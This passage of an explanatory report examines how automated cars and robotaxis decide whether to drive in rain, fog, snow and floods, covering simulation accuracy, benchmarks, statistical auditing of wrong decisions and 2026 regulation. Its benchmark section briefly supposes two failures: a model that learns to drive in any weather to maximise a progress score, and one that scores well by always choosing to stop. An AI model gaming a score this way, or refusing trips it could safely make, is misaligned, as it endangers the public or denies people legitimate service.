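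This reply works well for weather that covers a wide area or that other cars have already met, but it is much weaker for a sudden hailstorm or a single icy bridge. Suppose a service gives early warning of 90 fog banks in every 100, and one warning in three is false. For every 100 fog banks, the driver gets 90 early requests, 10 late ones and 45 pointless ones. Most drivers would probably accept that trade, but the 10 late requests would still come at the worst moment, to people used to having two minutes.

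So asking the driver to take over earlier makes the objection apply less often but doesn't answer it. In the remaining cases, the system has to slow down and keep driving safely for as long as the driver needs. It gets closer to Level 4 as it gets better at this.

### What passengers in a driverless car can do

A robotaxi passenger has much less say. They can decide not to book, or they can end the ride early. Waymo's passengers can end a ride from the app or a screen in the car, and the car then looks for a place to pull over.

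Ending the ride may be a poor option in a storm. The car chooses where to stop, and the passenger may have to get out into heavy rain beside a flooded road with no other transport nearby. Asking the car to stop also doesn't help when it is already stuck, as some Waymo passengers in San Francisco found in November 2026.

No robotaxi company is known to let passengers order a car into water or fog that it has refused to enter. This is frustrating for a passenger who can see other cars getting through, and on Oak Street such a passenger might have been right. But a passenger in a hurry has a reason to underestimate the danger, and can't see what the sensors have detected. Other people also share the risk, because a stranded car can block an ambulance. It would be more sensible to let passengers report what they see, and to count a report that the water is over the kerb as a reason to turn back,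 without treating "it looks fine" as a reason to go on.

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of its Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is auditing how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, not how it handles weather, but the design also means that the decision to drive in a storm can't be left to the passenger. If a Cybercab stops in rising water, even a passenger who is a capable driver can't drive it out by hand.

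### When companies put trained drivers back in

Companies put trained drivers back behind the wheel to test a driverless car in weather it can't yet handle reliably, such as snow. The driver watches the road and takes over if the system makes a mistake. This lets the company collect data in weather too severe for its passenger service without relying on the software alone.

A test driver, like someone supervising driver assistance, may stop expecting serious mistakes if the system makes only one in 100 hours. Test drivers have some advantages over an ordinary owner, because they are trained, watching is their job, and the company can limit their shifts and tell them which faults to expect. But they can't stop a car on ice any faster than an owner can. At 100 km/h, a warning 5 seconds before impact comes about 10 seconds too late to stop.

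For that reason, it makes sense to begin winter tests at low speed on a closed track and move to public roads only once the system has shown that it can recognise ice. The test driver is a useful safeguard against mistakes that develop slowly enough to correct. On a slippery road, the safest course may be for the driver to slow down several seconds before a correction is needed.

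## How simulated driving tasks differ from the road

Companies do much of their bad-weather testing in simulation because they can't wait for a flood each time they change their driving software. People use the term "simulated driving" for three activities, and only one of them, engineering simulation, tests the software that drives a robotaxi.

- In engineering simulation, a company runs its actual driving software in an artificial world. The software receives artificial sensor data, and its commands move a virtual car.
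- In a driving simulator, a person sits at a steering wheel in front of screens while researchers measure what they do. Many of the experiments on taking over from an automated system work this way.
- In a benchmark or game, an AI model drives a car or answers questions about driving, and gets a score. The model usually has no connection with the software in any car on the road.

Driving simulators let researchers study how people behave in situations too dangerous to stage on a road, such as a handover in fog. But participants know they can't be hurt, so they may take risks they would avoid on a real motorway. The results are probably more reliable for comparing two warnings in the same fog than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need to take over on the road. They provide no evidence about how a company's software would drive, because the researchers may have scripted the car's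 behaviour.

Engineering simulations can include real equipment. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes software-in-the-loop tests, which run the driving software in a simulated environment, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a physical car responds to partly or fully virtual surroundings. For example, a real car could brake for a virtual pedestrian on a wet test track. The tyres and water would be real, and a late stop would hurt nobody, but engineers would still have to simulate how the rain hides the pedestrian.

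### Making artificial weather

A simulator can calculate the effects of weather from physics. For fog in a camera image, a common formula gives the brightness of each pixel as

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $d$ is its distance, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ is the rate at which fog dims light. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, so $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A dark car with a brightness of 20 stands 50 metres away on a road with a brightness of 60, in fog with a brightness of 200. In the simulated image, the car's brightness is about 160 and the road's is about 169, so the difference between them has shrunk from 40 to 9.

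The formula assumes fog is even, but real fog is patchy. For lidar and radar, *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a method that treats droplets as transparent spheres and scatters them irregularly around the sensor.

To simulate a slippery road, engineers can lower the friction coefficient in their model of the tyres. A small error in the coefficient can greatly change the stopping distance. If the simulator uses 0.2 for ice whose real coefficient is 0.1, a car braking from 50 km/h stops in 49 metres in the simulation but 98 metres on the road. A simulator that uses one coefficient for the whole road also can't reproduce what happens when a car has its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on asphalt, where it may pull to one side as it brakes.

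Engineers can also add fog or snow to a recording made on a clear day. This keeps the real street, but the traffic behaves as it did in dry weather. Wang and colleagues point out that simulated data don't reproduce the snow that covers other cars or the ice and drops that stick to a real sensor.

A recording doesn't change in response to the software's decisions. If the recorded car stopped before a puddle and the software would have driven on, the recording can't show what would have happened next. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a driving model, notes that tests using recordings, called "open-loop" tests, hide errors that would build up during actual driving. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands change what its sensors receive next.

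A newer method generates the whole scene with an AI model. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. The system produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather with a text prompt or start from an ordinary dashcam video. The examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

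Scenes like these could let Waymo test its software in weather that its cars have never driven in. But a generated flood can look convincing even if the water reflects laser light incorrectly, and Waymo gives no figures for how closely the artificial data match real data. The company published the simulated scene of the flooded cul-de-sac about two months before a real flood swept away one of its cars in San Antonio. It hasn't said whether its simulated tests had included flooded higher-speed roads, so the accident doesn't show that the simulation failed.

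### Adding test tracks and road miles

Waymo said in 2025 that it prepares for winter by combining simulation with driving on closed courses and public roads. Its cars drove in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. On closed courses, engineers made them lose traction on ice. Simulation let engineers continue the work after the snow melted and cover events too rare to wait for, such as the previous winter's snowfall in New Orleans.

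Combining road tests with simulation makes sense because a company can't schedule a blizzard for a road test, and a simulated one may be inaccurate. Waymo wrote in its earlier post on forecasting that it uses weather data collected by its fleet to evaluate and improve its simulated weather. Neither account reports how accurate the simulation was.

Test tracks also differ from the road because their rain comes from nozzles, which can produce less rain than their setting indicates. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test site, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN, a French facility, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h. A company that tested its cars at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting and wrote 50 mm/h into its weather limit would have evidence only up to about 31 mm/h.

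Artificial rain also varies within a test area. In the study's own setup, which covered only 2.4 by 7.2 metres, the equivalent rainfall was 11.5 mm/h along one path and 8.3 mm/h along another. The choice of nozzles can also change the apparent effect of heavier rain. The study describes an earlier experiment in which a lidar returned fewer points from its target as the rain got heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different nozzle arrangement, which had changed the size and spread of the drops.

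### The gap between simulated and real weather

Engineers call the difference between a simulation and the real world the reality gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that when a simulator is easier than the road, software can pass tests it would fail in reality, giving engineers false confidence, and that when it is harder, engineers can spend their time fixing faults that don't exist.

Wang and colleagues found that simulated weather can make detection scores either too high or too low. They drove around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars, recording real snow and fog. They also added simulated snow and fog to clear-weather recordings. They then tested how well detection models trained only on clear-weather data found cars in both sets. The table shows the models' scores, where higher is better. The simulated scores are from whichever simulation method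 came closest to the real result.

| Sensor and weather | Score in real weather | Closest simulated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 33.2 | −39% |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 33.2 | −43% |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | −35% |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 23.1 | −9% |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | +69% |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 | +187% |

The simulated snow impaired the lidar more than real snow does, so a company that relied on the simulation might keep its cars off roads they could handle. The camera results in fog are more worrying because the model scored almost three times as well in the best simulation as in real fog.

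The simulation may have caused only part of the error, because the real and simulated scenes came from different drives. One radar scored 32.6 in real light snow but only 9.0 in real fog, although fog hardly affects radar. The foggy scenes were probably harder for another reason, such as the distance or position of the cars. A fairer test would record the same parked cars in fog and in clear air, then add simulated fog to the clear recording.

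Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30 percent of the real one. That is a loose standard for setting a weather limit. If a simulator puts a car's detection range at 100 metres but the real range is 70, the simulation would allow 58 mph on a slippery wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The real car could stop in time only at 48 mph or below.

A simulator that closely matches the road in one respect may not match it in others. For example, it can produce realistic images but wrongly predict whether the car stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and the road or tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

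How accurate a simulator has to be depends on the test. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. In the San Antonio flood, for example, Waymo's car detected the water but drove on. Engineers could test for that fault without simulating realistic water, by giving the planner an input that marks the lane ahead as possibly impassable and checking whether the car stops.

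Testing whether the sensors detect the water requires a much more realistic simulation, and data from real floods to compare it with. *FRED* (2026) presents sensor data from flooded roads and describes a critical lack of such data in public. One of the main earlier collections, Puddle-1000, had 985 labelled images. Similarly, *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three fog densities, comes with a warning to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

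### Benchmarks in which an AI model drives

Bench2Drive is a common benchmark, or standard test, for comparing AI driving models. According to *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), it has 220 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 44 types of traffic situation and varied weather. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real drives, many of them in rain, sleet, snow and fog. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla round cones in a car park. That test has no bad weather, but it shows what changes when a model has to control a moving car.

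| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it can do | How it is scored | Can stopping or refusing win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data | Drive the virtual car along a route | Routes finished, plus a combined driving score | Stopping for a hazard can help; refusing to set off cannot |
| Yan and colleagues | Camera images, with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead views | Choose an answer | Share of correct answers | A cautious answer can be correct, but there is no trip to refuse |
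| Ramabadran and colleagues | Camera images, speed and steering angle | Set the steering, speed and duration, or stop | Distance along the course, then time | No |

Bench2Drive's combined driving score rewards progress. *VECTOR-Drive* lists an older system, TCP, that scored 40.7 despite successfully finishing only 15 percent of its routes. CARLA's usual scoring multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. If a collision halves the score, a model that hits something but finishes the route gets 50 out of 100, while one that stays parked because of a severe storm gets 0. A model trained to maximise this score would therefore learn to set off in any weather.

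*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists a leading driving score of 85.94. The score measures how well the model completes routes in a simulator, including some in simulated bad weather, but not whether it can recognise weather in which it should not drive at all.

A benchmark could reward stopping if its designers included a situation that requires it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a newer set of CARLA routes, pairs each unfamiliar situation with an ordinary one at the same place, so that researchers can measure the effect of the change alone. Researchers can also add their own situations. To apply this design to weather, they could test a model on the same street when it is dry and when it is flooded. The model would score well only if it completed the dry trip and did not attempt the flooded one.

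### Asking a language model whether to go

Researchers do not appear to have published any test in which they asked a language model whether a car should start a trip in bad weather and then compared its answer with what happened. They have tested related choices.

In an example from *Application of Multimodal Large Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the researchers showed a model a wet road and asked for "a decision as a driver". The model's answer was to slow down and keep its distance. The published answers also include advice to consider pulling over if conditions become too hazardous. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to drive, because the answers don't specify how much rain would be too hazardous.

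*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) gave eight models written descriptions of 1,000 dangerous situations and asked for an evasive manoeuvre. The best model's answer matched the human driver's about 94 percent of the time. This is an imperfect measure, because the human may have chosen poorly or been lucky. The models also started with a description of what was happening, which a car has to work out for itself.

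Yan and colleagues come closest to testing a decision in real bad weather. Some of their questions are about what the car should do when visibility falls or it can't be sure about an object. Others are about where the danger is or whether a proposed path is safe.

| Model | Choosing a cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
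| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |

The two models nearly always chose the cautious action but often couldn't identify the danger. If caution is almost always the right answer to such questions, a model that always chooses to stop can score well but would be useless for running a taxi service. A good go/no-go test would need plenty of cases where driving is the right answer. Newer models may do better than these two.

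A model should also recognise when it doesn't have enough information. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked models each question twice, once with enough camera images to answer it and once with crucial evidence removed, when the correct response was to abstain. Without extra training, the strongest model answered 67 percent of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. It answered correctly, abstained correctly and located all the relevant evidence for only 22 percent of the question pairs.

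Those questions weren't about weather, and declining to answer a question is much easier than refusing to drive down a road, because a car that can't tell whether a lane is passable still has to stop, turn or drive on.

### One flooded lane in three settings

Suppose water 25 centimetres deep covers one lane of a city street at night. This situation could appear in a text question for a language model, in a simulator for a company's driving software, or on the road for a real car.

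| | Text question | Engineering simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | A description, perhaps including the depth | Artificial sensor data; the engineers know the depth | Real sensor data; perhaps nobody knows the depth |
| Available actions | Any advice, or a choice from a list | Any command the driving software can give | The same commands, limited by real grip and traffic |
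| Time | Usually as long as the model needs | Real time, or slower if the engineers choose | The car keeps moving during the decision |
| Cost of stopping | None, unless the scoring includes one | A lower score or a simulated collision | A blocked lane, a delayed passenger or a crash from behind |
| Consequences of error | A wrong answer | A failed test that engineers can repeat | A lost car, an injury or a death |
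| Who is answerable | Nobody, unless someone acts on the answer | The engineers and managers who rely on the test | The company if the car is driverless; the driver if it has driver assistance |

Posing a driving problem as text may remove the hardest part of it. *Safety4DM* (2026), which tests language models with safety questions, classifies floodwater by its deepest point. Water below 15 centimetres is mild, 15 to 30 is moderate, and anything deeper is severe. A model given a depth of 25 centimetres only has to look up the category, whereas a car has to estimate the depth of dark water from its surface.

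*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes a language model that can estimate flood depth, but it works on still images and needs more computing hardware than cars usually carry. The paper also calls current perception systems for self-driving cars "largely blind to standing water". That is too sweeping, since Waymo's car detected the water in San Antonio.

The available actions differ more than the table suggests. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) explains that language models for driving produce general commands, which other software has to turn into steering and braking. An answer of "stop" doesn't specify where to stop or how hard to brake. If a lorry is close behind, those details could determine whether stopping is safe.

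Slow responses are a serious problem for a large model that has to control a car directly. In the car park, where the car moved at little more than walking pace, GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a driving command and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car would cover 68 metres in 4.9 seconds, so it could drive into water before receiving the command to stop.

### Which conclusions carry over to a real car

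Simulation of the deployed software can support a conclusion about the real car, within its measured accuracy. Suppose a company tests its software in many simulated floods, and the car fails in a share $f$ of them. It then repeats some of the tests with real water on a track. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of all the tests in which the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality. The real failure rate is then at most

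$$f + \varepsilon$$

If $f$ is 1 percent and $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, the car could fail in up to 6 percent of real floods. Simulating a million more floods would make the estimate of $f$ more precise but would not change $\varepsilon$. To show with 95 percent confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 1 percent, the company would need about 300 matched tests with no cases of this kind. The result would apply only to floods like those on the track, so tests in still, shallow water would show little about a fast current.

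Simulation can also help compare two versions of the software. If the new version stops before a simulated flood that the old one entered, it has probably improved, even if the water isn't perfectly realistic. It might instead be responding to some quirk of the artificial water, but a few tests with real water should reveal that. A failure in simulation doesn't prove that the real car would fail, but it is a reason to repeat the test on a track.

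A language model's answer to a driving question does not show what a deployed car would do. The car runs different software, receives different information and has to act within a fraction of a second. The answer may not even predict how the same model would drive. Ramabadran and colleagues report that some models agreed to drive only when the researchers presented the task in certain ways. After each failed attempt, the researchers asked the model what had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly explained that it had misread the coloured cones and said it would ignore their colours, but it left the course at the same place on its next attempt.

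## Checking whether the decisions were right

Once driverless cars are in service, a company's safety team, a city or a regulator can review what the cars did in bad weather. Judging those decisions is hard because a dangerous one often causes no harm and leaves no evidence, and a sensible stop can look like a failure.

### The two errors and the records they leave

A go/no-go decision is wrong if the car or fleet drives when it should not have (a wrong go), or if it stops or stays parked when it could have driven (a wrong stop).

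| | Driving was safe enough | Driving was too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The car drove | An ordinary trip | Wrong go: a crash, a stranded car or a recall, but often no record at all |
| The car stopped or stayed parked | Wrong stop: a blocked lane, cancelled rides, complaints | Right stop: the same blocked lane, cancelled rides and complaints |

Driving into the San Antonio flood was clearly wrong, and stopping on Oak Street in San Francisco was probably wrong. Most cases are harder to classify. If a car gets through water that was too deep, the company's log shows a completed ride. If the car refuses to enter, city officials see a blocked street, and someone has to measure the water to find out whether the car was right.

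An investigator should judge a decision by what the car or the staff could have known at the time. Suppose a company ought to pause whenever the chance of dangerous flooding exceeds 5 percent, but it keeps its cars out on 20 separate days when the chance is 10 percent. If the days are independent, there is a 12 percent chance that no dangerous flooding occurs on any of them and the company has a clean record despite 20 wrong decisions.

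Staff have to write down their estimate of the risk before each decision so that the safety team can later compare it with the weather that followed. If staff put the chance of flooding at 5 percent on 200 days, there should have been flooding on about 10 of them. If there was flooding on 30, the estimates were too low and the company was probably sending cars out too often.

When a car wrongly decides to drive but no harm results, a safety team can find the mistake only by searching for it. If the fleet drove through standing water 10,000 times in a month, staff could pick 300 of the recordings at random and estimate the depth of the water in each from the kerbs and parked cars. If the water was not too deep in any of them, staff could be 95 percent confident that it was too deep in fewer than 1 percent of the 10,000 cases, which could still mean almost 100 mistakes.

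With the same sensors and software, a company can usually reduce one type of error only by making more of the other. In an invented example, a fleet encounters water across the road 10,000 times, and the water is impassable in 100 of those cases.

| Setting | Impassable water entered | Passable water refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 99 |
| Cautious | 2 | 990 |

The cautious setting prevents 8 wrong decisions to go but causes 891 more wrong stops, or about 111 for each one prevented. That is a good trade if entering a flood is 500 times as bad as a detour, but a much worse one if many of the stops block a street. An overseer who counts only flooded cars gives the company a reason to stop its cars at every puddle. Better detection can reduce both errors, and so can planning a detour before the car reaches the water.

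### Crashes by weather

Regulators have collected crash reports for longer than most other records of automated driving. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It concluded that vehicles with automated driving were less likely to crash than human-driven vehicles in most similar situations, but that their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

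The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it predates the floods of 2026 and much of the software in today's cars. It is also a poor guide to driving in rain, because a case-control study of this kind compares the circumstances of crashes without data on how far the vehicles drove in each kind of weather.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 driverless crashes happen in rain, compared with 10 of every 100 human crashes. The odds ratio is

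$$\frac{5/95}{10/90} \approx 0.47$$

The ratio would be the same if rain were equally dangerous for both groups and the driverless cars did about half as large a share of their driving in it, so the ratio doesn't show that the driverless cars handle rain about twice as well.

To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know how many miles the cars drove in each kind of weather. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 it sought to renew those rules for three years, with less burden on companies and a focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports don't provide the mileage, but the operator of a driverless fleet could supply it fairly easily, since the cars already record their location and can classify the weather.

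Even with the mileage, an analyst would have few crashes to study. If a fleet drives 100 million miles, 1 percent of them in heavy rain, and has two injury crashes per million miles in that rain, the analyst would expect two crashes. With two observed crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. A fleet with that record could be twice as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous.

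The incidents in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco are more recent than the matched study and show in detail how particular decisions failed. They aren't enough to work out how often such decisions fail, because the companies haven't published how many times their cars encountered floodwater and handled it correctly.

### The storms a fleet sits out

A fleet parked during the worst storms has no crashes in them, while human drivers who stay on the road do. This selection problem makes a direct comparison of their crash rates misleading, because the two groups have driven in different weather.

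In the following invented figures, robotaxis and human drivers are equally safe in every kind of weather. The robotaxis drive in the same mix of weather as the humans, except that they stay parked in severe storms.

| Weather | Crashes per million miles, for both | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3 | 85% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary rain | 6 | 13% | 13.3% |
| Severe storm | 30 | 2% | 0% |

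Overall, the human drivers have 3.9 crashes per million miles and the robotaxis have 3.4. The robotaxis appear to be about 14 percent safer only because they stay parked in bad weather.

An analyst can correct this by leaving out the human drivers' storm miles, which lowers their rate to 3.4 as well. The corrected comparison is fair for dry weather and ordinary rain, but it doesn't show how the robotaxis would do in a storm.

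A city may reasonably credit the company for pausing service, since parked cars don't crash. It should then also count the crashes that happen when passengers ride with human drivers instead. Of every million miles that people wanted to travel by robotaxi, 20,000 were during storms. If human drivers drove passengers for 60 percent of those miles, at 30 crashes per million miles, that adds 0.36 crashes to the total.

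The problem also arises within a single storm. A company may keep its cars off streets that flood while human drivers continue to use them, so its cars have easier routes in the same rain. The most cautious human drivers may also stay home, leaving the roads to people who are bolder or have no choice.

The best comparison is probably between robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets in the hours just before a pause. San Francisco on 18 November would be a good case, because the flooding trapped both. To calculate a rate for each group, an analyst would need the number of cars that got stuck and the distance the group drove.

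### What a clean record can show

Let $p$ be the probability that a car wrongly drives into impassable water when it meets some. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a wrong entry is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet meets impassable water 1,000 times and never drives in, its true rate of wrong entries could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, though it may be much lower. At 0.3 percent, a fleet that met impassable water 2,000 times a year would drive into it about six times. One wrong entry among the 1,000 would raise the upper limit to 0.47 percent, and two would raise it to 0.63 percent.

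Flood encounters are rarely independent. Cars that run the same software in the same storm meet similar muddy water in similar light, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians sometimes allow for this by calculating an effective number of encounters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of encounters in each storm, and $\rho$ measures how closely results from the same storm agree, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If the 1,000 encounters came from 20 storms with 50 in each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 169 independent encounters, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to about 1.8 percent. A safety team would learn more from a few encounters in each of many storms than from hundreds in a single storm.

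A software change weakens the evidence further, because the old encounters only show what the old version did. An update meant for construction zones might also change how the car weighs a sudden stop against the risk of being hit from behind, which could affect its response to water. If the new version has had only 50 encounters, all without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent.

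Ignoring the old record would be too strict when an update changes very little. The company can instead count each old encounter as a fraction of a new one. At 30 percent, 1,000 old encounters and 50 new ones count as 350, which gives an upper limit of about 0.9 percent. Choosing the fraction takes judgement, but the company can support its choice by replaying recorded floods through the new software. A regulator should ask who chose the fraction and whether they did so before seeing the results.

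A company that updates its software every month may never record 1,000 encounters with floodwater on a single version, especially if it keeps its cars away from streets that flood.

### What regulators can compel

Regulators can demand evidence that outsiders lack, and some can restrict a fleet directly.

| Source of authority | What it can compel | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, audited safety management, monitoring and data storage | Before approval and during service, once the regulation is in force |
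| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | A national process to adopt the rules, or a written explanation | After the vote of June 2026 |
| California's 2026 rules | Testing, data reports, and limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather | Before a permit and during service |
| US recall law | A remedy for a safety defect in every affected vehicle | After the company or NHTSA identifies the defect |

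### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Both UN regulations rely on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and contrasts it with a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

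The manufacturer therefore describes its own operational design domain, including the weather limit, and has to justify it. In a safety case for floods, the manufacturer might claim that the car detects deep water early enough to stop, that it then does not enter the water, and that staff close roads likely to flood. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reviewer who looked only at detection tests would miss a fault like the one in San Antonio.

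Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tests are credible, monitor the cars continuously after deployment and store safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. That standard is useful for a car facing a flooded lane, but it is less clear how it applies before a trip. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the global regulation requires proof that the system can safely perform the whole driving task, which under SAE International's definition excludes deciding whether to travel. A company's decision to send out its fleet would presumably come under safety management instead.

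The rules are also less specific about leaving the operational design domain (ODD) than a safety team might want. The UN working group has been writing guidance on how to interpret them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, which would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the part about driving outside the domain. The new wording is more neutral, which suits a car caught in sudden rain. It also makes it more important to record how long the car stayed outside its limits and what it did there.

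Another proposal for the same guidance covers the mitigated risk condition, the UN's newer term for the stopped state that ends a fallback. The regulation specifies when a car must reach this condition but not how, or what the final state should be, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on.

This leaves a gap in the record of wrong stops. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. But in an April 2026 proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International argued that the text doesn't require a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. On SAE's reading, if a robotaxi stopped across the last dry lane of a flooded street, it would comply with the rule, and its manufacturer wouldn't have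 to report the stop under this requirement. The minimum standard Smith demands would close this gap.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

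The global technical regulation doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the underlying agreement, including the United States, is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that finds it can't do so explains why in writing. Countries can also go further. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative said its national rules would build on the draft with more detailed provisions.

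### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can intervene more directly by limiting a company's fleet size, its locations, its speeds or the weather it drives in when public safety requires it, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department announced the rules on 28 April, with some taking effect immediately and others over the following months.

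It isn't clear whether the DMV has used this power to impose a weather limit on any company. Waymo announced the San Francisco pauses of November 2026 itself and did not cite a DMV order among its reasons, so the pauses aren't evidence of such a limit.

A useful order would need to be as detailed as a manufacturer's own weather limit, and would have to specify the gauge and averaging period for any rainfall figure. Otherwise the company and the department could disagree about whether a car had broken the order.

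A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service, or ten times as many for heavy vehicles. Those miles may include very little bad weather. If heavy rain fell during 1 percent of the driverless test miles, the company would have 500 miles of evidence from heavy rain, and it might have none if it tested during a dry Californian summer. In its announcement, the DMV doesn't mention a minimum distance in rain or fog.

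The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the description of a driverless car's safety case to include the car's operational design domain, its remote assistance, and the average and maximum delay in the connection to its remote assistants. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the company has to explain how the evidence supports its argument but does not have to submit all of it. The department can ask for more information about particular incidents. For weather, it would be sensible to ask for results from the worst conditions the company claims to handle, since an average over all test miles would mostly reflect clear days.

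The new reports should make wrong stops easier to count. Companies must report vehicle immobilisations, system failures, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. They must report immobilisations only for cars operating without a driver. The DMV also widened its definition of "manual intervention" in these cases to include a person driving the car away or a remote driver supporting it.

If stops are reported only when someone intervenes manually, some could go uncounted. Amy Gutiérrez's half-hour stop at a flooded junction might be one of them, depending on whether remote staff drove the car or only sent suggestions. The drivers stuck behind it would have waited just as long either way. Counting the minutes a car blocks a lane would measure the harm better.

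California has also stopped requiring reports that might have helped with the opposite error. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, including as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks only for cases where a driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. The old totals were hard to interpret, since a cautious driver could make a good system look bad. But it is unclear whether companies must report a test driver taking over because a working system is about to drive into a flood. They should at least keep records of those cases for their own safety teams.

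Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. If a robotaxi drives past a "road closed" sign into water, or illegally blocks a junction to avoid the water, the notice creates a record that doesn't depend on the company's account. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

A city's most useful power during a storm is probably the emergency geofence, an electronic order to keep driverless cars out of an area. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The cars then need time to get out, and flooding may block their way. A car on high ground might be safer where it is, so officials should check the exits before they order an area cleared.

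### Recalls

A recall can change where and when a fleet drives, and it applies nationwide. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate, and it can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to issue one. The agency doesn't have to write a rule about weather first, because the law covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

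As an interim remedy in recall 26E026, Waymo kept its cars off higher-speed roads when flood risk was elevated. Waymo controls its own fleet, so it could apply the restriction to every car at once. A traditional recall depends on owners bringing their cars to a garage, which some never do.

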